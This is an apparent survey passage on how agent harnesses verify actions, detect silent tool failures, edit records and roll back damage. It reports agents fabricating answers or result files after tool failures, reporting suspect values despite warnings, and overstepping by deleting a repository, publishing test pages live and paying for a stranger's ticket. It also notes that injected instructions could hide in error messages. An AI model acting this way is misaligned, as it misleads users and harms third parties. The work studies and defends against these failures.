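In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used an airline customer service benchmark whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. They wrote and tested four gates, short programs that read the database before a change and block the change if it would break a rule. One gate blocks cancellations that aren't allowed because of the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken.

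With the gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the uncertainty interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. In one task, the user lies to try to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate solved this task in all 16 runs, while those without it solved it at most once in 16, because the gate uses the booking rather than the user's story.

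How well a gate works depends on its rule. The cancellation gate blocked 161 times, always correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42 times and was correct only twice. Gates brought no gain in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools enforce their own rules. Blocking an action also doesn't give the agent a better plan. On one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs.

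### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making when

*c* < *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the check, *p* is the chance that it reveals an error, and *L* is the loss it would prevent. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, derives this rule for a traveler whose planned road may be closed. There, *L* is the difference between the best route for someone who learns of the closure in time and the best route for someone who has already driven into it.

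Suppose an agent copies a report into an archive, with a 2% chance that the copy fails. Listing the archive to check costs 1 cent. If the original stays in place, the agent can repair a failed copy later for perhaps 20 cents of repeated work. The check would save 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 cents on average, which is less than it costs, so the agent should skip it.

Now suppose the agent is about to delete the original, and rewriting the report would cost $500. The same check saves 0.02 × $500 = $10 on average, a thousand times its price. It would pay for itself even if only one copy in 50,000 failed. The rule therefore works without an exact value for *p*, as long as *p* is clearly above *c*/*L*.

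*L* includes only losses that the check can still prevent. Once the agent has deleted the original, *L* is zero, so the agent should run the listing after the copy and before the deletion. A check can also come too soon, as in Boutilier's example of a traffic jam that may clear hours before the driver gets there. An early check is worth less if the agent will check again later.

Real checks miss some errors and raise false alarms. If a check catches a share *d* of errors, and flags a share *f* of correct actions at a cost of *F* each, the condition becomes

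*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* < *p* × *d* × *L*

The baggage gate shows why the extra terms matter. It adds almost no overhead, but nearly all the changes it blocked were ones the agent should have made.

### Who writes the conditions?

As with Shakey's action descriptions, someone has to write these conditions, and a careless one is easy to satisfy. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) describes an office assistant built on a classical planner, in which every action has its own success test written in Python. The test for reading a data file checks only that the result is a table, so an empty table or one from the wrong file would pass.

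Conditions can also leave out side effects. When Gemini 3 Flash paid for a stranger's plane ticket along with the user's, the condition "the cheapest ticket is booked" would still have been met. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) addresses this by comparing all changes to a database with the approved changes, which exposes an extra write even when the goal has been met.

Several systems reduce the work of writing checks. *StateMirror* (2026) treats a programming agent's tool call as faulty if any assumption behind it is false in the current workspace. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) translates the written policy of an in-car assistant into executable rules at the start of a conversation. It also keeps a list of the driver's requests and checks claims of success against it. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), the model supplies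 a test command and its expected result, and the harness runs the command before accepting the task as finished.

Each shortcut brings its own risk of error. A translated rule can be as wrong as the handwritten baggage gate, and a model that has misunderstood the task may write a test that accepts its wrong result.

### Asking for a check or enforcing one

Agents left alone rarely check their work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that programming agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their file-editing steps with a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run. They compared 17 ways to get seven models to check more, on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, averaged over the models.

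| What the harness did | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for checks in the opening instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Sent reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Sent the agent back to recheck when it tried to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Had a separate model review the result | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Requiring an agent to recheck its own work was not reliably better than asking it to. The versions that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish cost about 50% to 75% more than no intervention, while the separate reviewer added at most 25%. These results support the objection that a model checking its own work misses the same problems it missed while doing it. In one task, an agent tested its search pattern and declared it finished, but in all its tests the date came after the network address. The reviewer tried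 a line with the date first, and the pattern failed.

The reviewer was a different model from the agent and started with a fresh record, but the study does not show which difference mattered more. *StateAct* (2026) relies on the fresh record, giving its reviewer only the task and access to the machine so that the agent's own account cannot mislead it. Zhang and colleagues found mixed support for that choice, since reviewers that also saw the agent's full history did better on Terminal-Bench but worse on visual tasks.

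Checks can do damage. One agent deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This also removed the script that published the website, and the agent failed a task that it passed when it was not told to check. Another agent published test pages to the live site and left them there. The verifier in *Verified Tool Calls* avoids this because it is read-only, and Zhang and colleagues did not allow their reviewer to change the agent's work.

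Enforcement helps most when the harness can check the condition itself. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), 4.3% of an agent's writes came before a required verification step. When the harness blocked such writes, none of 467 got through, and the success rate stayed about the same (49.0% against 46.2%). A stricter design that also fixed the order of the work cut success to 20.0%.

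Requiring the CAD agents to look at measurements worked for a related reason, since the harness supplied evidence that the model had not produced. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports that checking postconditions reduced false final claims by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs, but that the benefit varied by model because some models already did part of the checking themselves. For the airline gates, the most useful comparison would be with stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt, but neither Reddy and colleagues nor anyone else has run it.

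## Checking what the tools report

A check on an action's effect is only as reliable as the tool that reads the result. If a query returns a plausible but wrong number, the agent may accept a failed action as complete or pass the number on to the user, and nothing in the reply will look unusual.

### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compares this kind of fault with explicit errors. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. The harness injected one fault into each run, except for a set of fault-free runs. It made a call time out, removed a tool, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a wrong value in the usual format. The wrong value might be a number changed by 20% to 60%, or a list with one item missing.

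The experiment covered 1,920 runs. A language model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without knowing which runs were faulty. This judge agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 runs that both classified.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

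Agents objected to about a quarter of correct results (last row), so some of their objections to wrong values probably had nothing to do with the error. Suppose agents recognize a share *x* of the wrong values and object to the rest as often as they object to correct ones. Then *x* + (1 − *x*) × 0.268 = 0.588, which gives *x* ≈ 0.44, so on that assumption agents recognized fewer than half of the wrong values.

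False alarms also make an agent's objection hard to act on. If 2% of tool results were wrong, then out of every thousand results, agents would object to about 12 wrong ones and 263 correct ones.

The detection rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within one percentage point of one another, although each kind called for a different response. Timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step, so timing does not explain the gap between their detection rates either.

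Wrong values in tool results seemed to have little effect on the final state. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and runs with a wrong value matched a fault-free run almost as often, at 60.4%. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But an agent that reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user leaves the environment unchanged, so comparing final states misses the most likely harm.

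Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions replanned 10.4 percentage points more often than their counterparts but did not recover more often. They also noticed faults 9.3 points less often. Scoring may explain part of this last gap, because an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

Some written reasoning does seem to help. When Kaynar and colleagues made agents issue commands without writing any reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of faulted runs. This is compatible with the result in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, because even the non-reasoning models in that paper had instructions to work step by step.

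Telling models to check after every call whether the result was as expected did not improve how often they detected wrong values, which was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 received this instruction. Sun and colleagues earlier found that a short warning helped, but their models judged a single output on request, while the Haiku models had to notice the problem in the middle of a task.

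### From a false value to a false answer

Kaynar and colleagues tested four models. Depending on the model, 19% to 68% of faulted runs ended with the right answer, and 6% to 26% ended with a confident fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often.

The runs suggest that agents will invent an answer without first trying several times to get the real one. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of cases, so they mostly accepted the data when they first received it. With lasting faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. The number of retries also varies with the fault and the model, so this comparison does not show that retrying reduces fabrication.

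Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested whether an error signal affects how often a model fabricates after a tool fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only by calling a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and the tool never returned a usable value. When the tool's reply had an error status, the model never invented a value or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but the value had been blacked out, it invented one or the other in 45.3% of cases, sometimes by giving the placeholder as the answer.

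A short instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering reduced the model's overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool reply in the test was unusable, so the result doesn't show how often the model would reject good data.

The instruction also works only if the model notices that something is wrong. A blacked-out balance is easy to spot, but a partial table can look complete. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never make up a value, the fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but stayed at about 40% for partial data.

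They also built a monitor that combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the model watches the agent's steps and can send corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, the code checks whether the stated values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. If the answer fails these checks, the agent can revise it once. The monitor raised the share of runs with correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

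It helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Most of those runs produced no error, so the monitor never acted. The final check could not help much either, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the data the agent received.

### A second source or a known constraint

Engineers who build robots and aircraft have long had to detect sensors that give false but plausible readings. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky first calculate a residual, the difference between readings that ought to agree, and then decide whether a sensor is faulty.

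If a robot's wheel sensors show that it has driven straight towards a wall for 10 seconds at 0.5 meters per second, its distance sensor should show the wall 5 meters closer. If the distance sensor shows the wall only 2 meters closer, the residual, or difference between the two, is 3 meters, and the system has to determine whether that is large enough to count as a fault. Using the known relation between speed, time and distance in this way, in place of a second distance sensor, is called "analytical redundancy".

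The residual shows that something is wrong, but the robot needs a third reading to tell whether the wheels slipped or the sensor failed.

An agent that has one plausible number from one tool can't calculate a residual, because it has nothing to compare the number with. It can catch a false value only by checking it against a second source or against something it knows must be true. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* gives the examples of a vehicle's fuel level that exceeds the capacity of its tank and a list that is shorter than it was a moment earlier.

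### SilentGuard and the count that must add up

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data from another. Some APIs ignore any part of a request that they do not recognize. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports that, when sent requests with plausible mistakes, 11 of 15 public research APIs mishandled at least one without reporting an error. The chemistry database ChEMBL ignored a misnamed filter and returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

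The SilentGuard system tests results against invariants, which are properties that must hold if the API is working correctly. For example, the number of records that match a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total. Suppose an agent asks how many of the 120 tumor samples in a catalog passed quality control. If 90 passed, the count of samples that did not pass must be 30.

| Query | Working API | API that ignores the quality condition |
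|---|---|---|
| Tumor samples that passed | 90 | 120 |
| Tumor samples that did not pass | 30 | 120 |
| Sum of the two | 120 | 240 |
| All tumor samples | 120 | 120 |

The agent sends only the first query and gets a reasonable-looking 120 from the faulty API. The harness sends the other two, finds that 240 does not equal 120, and detects that the API did not answer the question. The check does not require the right answer. For a request with several conditions, the harness repeats the check for each one.

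SilentGuard has similar checks for other requests. Every record in a filtered list must match the filter, and the list's length must match the reported total. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* describes a case where an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent calls them "the records". The length check would catch this if the API also reported the total. Another check compares the parameter names in a request with the API's published list.

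When a result fails an exact check, the harness resends the request. If the new result fails too, the harness removes the number from the reply and accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

Dip and colleagues tested this on 36 counting tasks with seven open models. When the API was faulty, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent nearly always reported that it could not determine the count. With a working API, accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

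They then calculated the outcome if a quarter of all tasks had a fault. With SilentGuard, agents would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Whether SilentGuard is worth using depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

The protection was weaker against faults it was not designed for. On six new kinds of fault, which Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%. They also tried a version that recalculated suspect counts in a different way. It recovered many correct counts on the original faults, but on the new ones it returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified.

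### Evidence and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested whether a language model can judge if a result is trustworthy without the extra queries. They had gpt-oss-120b judge results with and without seeing what those queries returned, and its verdict either went to the agent as advice or made the harness withhold the count. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the API was faulty.

| | Verdict as advice | Harness withholds the count |
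|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the request and reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge also sees the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without the extra queries, the judge had almost no evidence. A count of 120 tumor samples is as believable as a count of 90, so a better judge would face the same problem.

With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. The agent received these flags as advice but still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Agents may do this because they assume they have to give a number. When the prompt explicitly allowed the answer "cannot be determined", a warning from the harness reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

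Newer models also needed a guard. Without one, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulty runs, the highest rate of the three GPT-5.6 models tested. A warning alone cut this to 11.3%, but Sol's accuracy with a working API fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. With SilentGuard, Sol gave no wrong counts in faulty runs and was always correct when the API worked.

A check that identifies the cause of an error can also help the agent recover. On nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave the open models documentation with one incorrect filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from comparing parameter names with the published list. That check rejected the incorrect name and showed the agent the valid ones, whereas a failed count shows only that something is wrong.

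### Warnings instead of blocks

Few tools have a constraint as exact as the count identity. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) therefore learns likely constraints from runs without faults, such as that a price is positive or that a returned identifier matches the requested one. When a result breaks one of these constraints, the harness keeps the result and adds a warning that names the problem and lists other tools that could do the same step.

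On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step jobs with injected faults, the warning with its list of tools raised the share of jobs completed across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain came from the list: in a separate test, a warning without it did no better than no warning, and putting the list back added 11.4 percentage points. This is consistent with the parameter check, which also gave the agent something to do next.

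The learned rules cover only certain kinds of error. In another test, someone who had not seen the rules wrote faults based on real production incidents. The monitor detected about 46% of them. On one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. Its warnings did not improve task completion in this test.

When Dip and colleagues tried the same method on their counting tasks, 72.2% of answers under faults were wrong with the method and 74.0% without it. Only 3.5% of faulty runs violated the rules, because a wrong count is still a positive number in the right field.

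A correct result can also break a learned rule. On fault-free ToolMaze jobs, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that the warnings helped five runs succeed and made five others fail. SilentGuard likewise only warns when a result breaks a learned rule, and withholds a result only when it fails an exact check.

### False data that passes every check

An invariant rules out only the values that break it. Suppose the tumor catalog also has 10 samples marked "pass-provisional", and the API wrongly counts them as having passed. It returns 100 that passed and 20 that did not. The identity still holds because these add up to the correct total of 120, even though the number that passed is 10 too high.

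The same happens when the stored data is wrong. If a technician entered a failed sample as passed, every query for that sample's result will return the same error. The harness compares the API's answers only with one another, so it cannot detect a mistake that they all share. To catch the mistake, it would need an independent source, such as the laboratory's original records. A copy of the database would contain the same mistake.

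The agent can also send the wrong query and get a correct answer to it. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from the real APIs and found that the count identity would have caught eight. Of the other 52, the agent had dropped one of the conditions in 14 and had written a different query whose results were consistent in 38. A harness can remove a record that doesn't belong in a list, but it can't detect a missing record if the reported total omits it too.

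An agent can't check some tool results for internal consistency. If a medical record states that a patient has no allergies, nothing else in the tool's reply has to agree with that statement.

Correct data can also fail a supposedly exact check. If 90 of the 120 tumor samples passed quality control, 25 failed and five have no result, the passed and failed counts add up to 115 instead of 120. The same problem can occur in a live database when someone adds a record between two queries.

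### How the agent learns of an error

When a check catches a silent failure, the harness has to tell the agent about it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied how the form of that message affects what the agent does next. They tested 13 open models on errors that required the agent to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user.

Errors usually appear only in the tool's reply. When a temporary failure was presented this way, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Restating the error in a user message improved the next action for most models, as did adding a sentence of guidance on what to do.

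As a side effect, removing the failed call from the record made Llama-3.3-70B far less likely to stop after an error it could not fix. The model correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original record, but in only 2% when the harness replaced the failed call with a note in the earlier user message. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. This last format was the best compromise overall, but most other models gained little from it and one did slightly worse.

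Woo and colleagues built guidance for handling tool errors into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this guidance raised success by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The software has to identify each error from its wording, and it chose the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A comparison program that was given the type of every fault did 17 to 19 points better.

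The new message also made a programming agent more honest in a small test where it had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs with the message. Without the message, it made up a result file in a third of the runs with one model and half with the other.

Moving an error into a user message could give authority to a malicious instruction hidden in the error, because models give more weight to users than to tools. According to the guidance for temporary errors, a retry should succeed, so the model could also pay a supplier twice unless the harness checks whether the first payment went through before retrying.

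## Correcting the history and undoing the damage

Harnesses make small edits to an agent's record, such as moving an error from a tool reply to a user message, and much larger ones, such as replacing most of the record with a summary or deleting a failed step. These edits don't change the files and databases the agent has worked on, so the record can look correct while the mistake remains in them.

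### Why harnesses edit the record

The most common reason for rewriting an agent's history is its length. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most programming harnesses have the model summarize the record once it fills about 90–95% of the available space, a step called compaction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much summarizing an agent's record reduces its ability to finish a task. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway through, and had one of twelve models cut the record to about a tenth of its length. The agent then finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. The loss is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the agent in this test could take no more steps than the original run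 had needed and so had little room to redo lost work.

Work survived summarization better when it was saved outside the record. On programming tasks, success rose from 64.0% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 86.1% when it came three-quarters of the way through, partly because the code was still in the repository. On web research, where the findings existed only in the record, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% between the same two points.

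Instructions, too, usually exist only in the record. Salle and colleagues used programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

A harness may also hand an unfinished task to another model. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted programming agents at 181 points and gave the half-finished code to a successor, with or without an account of the earlier work. Providing an account reduced the median number of steps and tool replies by 20–59%, depending on the successor and the kind of account, but the share of tasks solved rose by only 1–15 percentage points. The prompt told the successor to check the account against the code before relying on it.

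The last reason is to repair the record after an error. Replacing a failed step in the record with a correct one seems sensible given self-conditioning. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the effects of the failed step remain in the world.

### The same correction, written two ways

They used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up candidates and committing one to each square. They saved the exact record and grid from 319 unfinished runs in which the agent had committed a wrong value, so that they could restart each run from the same moment with different records. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, took over with up to 24 steps each.

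The recovery score is the share of the next two or three squares needing work that held the right value at the end. These squares usually included the one with the error. Every version used the same grid, which still contained the wrong value.

| Record given to the new model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
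| Rewritten so that the agent seems to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The empty note had the same position, sender role and length as the truthful one, so the truthful note's gain of 15.2 points did not come simply from adding a message. The researchers also padded the unedited and rewritten records to equal length. Rewriting the record lowered performance by 6.4 points, so supplying the correct value in a note worked better than writing it into the record by 21.6 points.

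The rewritten record did not beat the unedited one, even though the unedited one showed the wrong value, so models don't seem to just copy values they can see. A better explanation is that the new model uses the record to work out what remains to be done and skips a square that looks finished. But only 2.3 of the 6.4 points came from the rewritten square. The rest came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that.

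A follow-up experiment gives this account some support. The researchers falsely recorded one of two squares as corrected, then actually corrected either that square or the other one. Recovery on the remaining squares was 4.6 points higher when they corrected the square named in the false record. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two squares, usually the later one, so the effect may be due to the square's position instead.

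The experiment does not show that the note's truthfulness caused the difference in results. The note also came in a user message, left the error visible and implied that work remained, while the rewritten record did none of these things. Separating these effects would require testing a false note and a truthful rewrite as well.

The truthful note also requires the correct value, which a harness seldom has. In another set of runs, a note that identified the error without giving a replacement had no clear effect. A note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, compared with 16.5 for the full note.

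### When the receipt and the database disagree

Pakhomov and colleagues also changed the state of the world while keeping the record the same. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that store their data in a database. In 65 tasks, they stopped the agent just after its first successful change to the data, such as creating an email draft. They then either kept or removed that change, and separately varied whether the receipt they gave the next model reported success or failure.

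| Share of tasks completed | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 28% | 49% |
| Failure receipt | 45% | 38% |

The success receipt lowered the completion rate by 16.9 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10.4 points when the change was present. The difference between these effects, called the interaction, is 27.3 points (97.5% interval 14.2 to 41.5). It would have been about zero if the models had always checked the database and ignored the receipt.

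After a success receipt, the models repeated the request in 53% of runs when the change was missing and in 10% when it was present, so they often detected the missing change despite the receipt. A false failure receipt could lead to duplicates. In tasks where the change added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

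The researchers repeated the test with six more models. The interaction was positive for all eight, ranging from 2 points for GPT-4o mini to 62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o. It was clearly above zero for six models at the 97.5% level and for seven at the usual 95%. The exception, GPT-4o mini, repeated the request in more than half its runs regardless of the receipt's contents and whether the change was there.

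The wording of the receipts may explain part of the interaction. The failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's ordinary confirmation. The comparison would be fairer if both receipts were equally detailed.

These experiments do not show how often records and worlds disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the moments and wrote the edits. The original runs give some indication. In AgentCE-Bench, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and in 393 of them (37%) the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed. Those receipts were accurate, because the tool had stored the wrong value the agent chose. In AppWorld, all 72 successful changes were in the database as reported.

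### Four ways to repair the world

To clean up an agent's history safely, a harness must also repair the damage the agent did to the world. There are four basic ways to repair the damage.

| Method | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the failed action | Move the March file again after freeing disk space |
| Correct forward | Keeps the present state and fixes it with new actions | Rewrite a damaged paragraph |
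| Restore | Puts back a saved copy of an earlier state | AWS support restored Grigorev's database from a snapshot |
| Compensate | Takes a new action that cancels the old one's effect | Cancel a hotel booking |

A case in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how correcting forward can fall short. An agent had to fix an astronomy software library, produce a catalog of image files and leave six deliberately faulty test files unchanged. It fixed the library, but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting that overwrote the faulty files with valid ones.

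When the agent tried to correct the mistake by continuing from its current state, it made new faulty files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents differed from the originals, so the agent met only the first nine of the ten requirements. Restarting from the beginning restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts succeeded. In a separate run with the same mistake, the agent returned to the moment just before it ran the catalog program. This kept the repairs and restored the original files, and the agent met all ten requirements.

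### Rewinding the record and the files together

AgentRewind, the system used in that last run, saves the record and the working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a short account of what went wrong. The system then restores the record and the folder to that point and adds the account to the record.

Zhuang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks to test which parts mattered. After each submission, a checker showed the agent the first requirement it had not met.

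| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Record and files, with an account of the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files only, with the account | 65.9% |
| Nothing (the agent corrected forward) | 62.2% |
| Record and files, without the account | 51.2% |
| Record only, with the account | 43.9% |

Restoring only the record did worse than restoring nothing. This agrees with the AgentCE-Bench result, because in both cases the record no longer showed changes that were still in the world.

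AgentRewind also rescued 15 of 50 runs that were already stuck, while correcting forward rescued four. Its advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, where it completed 83.1% of tasks and correcting forward completed 78.7%. Many of the 82 engineering tasks include operations that the ordinary tools cannot reverse, which probably favors rewinding.

The account of the failed attempt has to be selective. The system in Yu, Yao and colleagues' *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) keeps lessons about how the environment works and drops claims about the current state. After the astronomy agent rewinds, "the catalog is finished" is false, but "this setting overwrites faulty files" is still true. The system also looks for the latest saved point that removes the cause of the failure, so the agent loses as little good work as possible. It raised average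 success by up to 6.6 percentage points over other methods.

### Planarian: undoing changes on other machines

AgentRewind restores only the files in the working folder. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends recovery to running programs and remote databases. The system runs local commands in a sandbox and sends all remote calls through an intermediary program that logs them.

To save a state, called a statepoint, Planarian waits for current calls to finish and freezes the sandbox. It saves the files and the memory of running programs, records its position in the log of remote calls, and lets the sandbox continue. It doesn't copy the remote database because it may not have permission.

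To return to a statepoint, Planarian stops the sandbox and works backward through the remote calls made since then, issuing a compensating action for each. Then it restores the local files and programs. Suppose an agent installs some software, saves a statepoint, creates a report and registers it in a remote database. Rolling back removes the report and its database entry but keeps the software.

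Compensation requires preparation because a database may not keep the old version of a row after an update. Before an update or deletion runs, Planarian saves the affected rows in the same transaction so it can restore them later. It records the identifiers of new rows so it can delete them. If it cannot make a call reversible, it blocks it. The prototype supports only SQL.

Planarian adds a message to the agent's record that announces the rollback, describes the restored state and lists what happened in earlier attempts from that point. Unlike AgentRewind, it leaves the abandoned steps in the record, where they could still mislead the agent. Guo and colleagues did not test whether removing them would work better.

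Saving state frequently added little time to the tasks. The comparison system saved a full copy each time, while Planarian saved only what had changed.

| Tasks | Extra time, Planarian | Extra time, full copies |
|---|---|---|
| System administration | 1% | 20% |
| Software building and configuration | Under 3% | 59% |
| Changes to a remote database | 3% | Not tested |

These tests replayed recorded actions, so they measure the overhead of saving and restoring but not whether an agent knows when to roll back. Three games provide some evidence on that. An agent that could use Planarian to return to an earlier state after losing scored 15 times as much in Mario within 100 steps as an agent without Planarian, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Part of the gain may come from changes in the games' timing, because an agent also beat the one without Planarian when Planarian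 saved its states but never restored them.

### What cannot be restored

Sending an email is a simple example of an action that an agent cannot fully undo. Deleting the sender's copy does not remove the message from the recipient's inbox, and even if it did, the recipient might already have read it. The agent can send a second email to correct the first, but this does not make disclosed information private again.

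In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the full earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They also sorted 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be undone.

| Class | Tools |
|---|---|
| No effect on the outside state | 333 |
| Exactly restorable | 31 |
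| Compensable at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | 39 |
| Irreversible | 115 |

By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything can do something irreversible. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, his ratings matched only 75. In most of the other 73 cases, he rated the tool as harder to undo, often because of different assumptions about who might see the change.

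Restoring a saved state can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by a colleague, and then restored the original. This erased the colleague's edit in all eight tests. A program that compared the versions could remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it did not change the file.

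The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and undoing the agent's action deleted both. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check against the saved state would have passed. Planarian avoids this problem by assuming that nobody else changes the part of the remote service the agent is using.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause it to repeat an action that already took effect. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that repeats a bank transfer after a rollback. The model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts the transfer as a new payment. An idempotency key stored outside the restored state would prevent this.

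*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that Planarian's rollback works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. For example, a hotel may charge a cancellation fee or refuse to cancel. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects on outside services.

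A harness can reduce the need for recovery by delaying irreversible actions. If an agent has to update a spreadsheet, save a report and email the report to a client, it can leave the email as a draft until it has checked the other two. If the report turns out to be wrong, the agent can still replace it before the client sees it.

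## Stopping or asking when uncertain

An agent that has drafted an email still has to decide whether to send it. If it is unsure that the report is right, it can stop or ask the user. In 2023, robotics researchers used a statistical method called conformal prediction to set how uncertain a robot should be before it asks for help.

### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a system for robots that get their next step from a language model. For example, a user might ask the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo handles each step as follows:

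1. The model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each answer is that option's score.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a fixed threshold.
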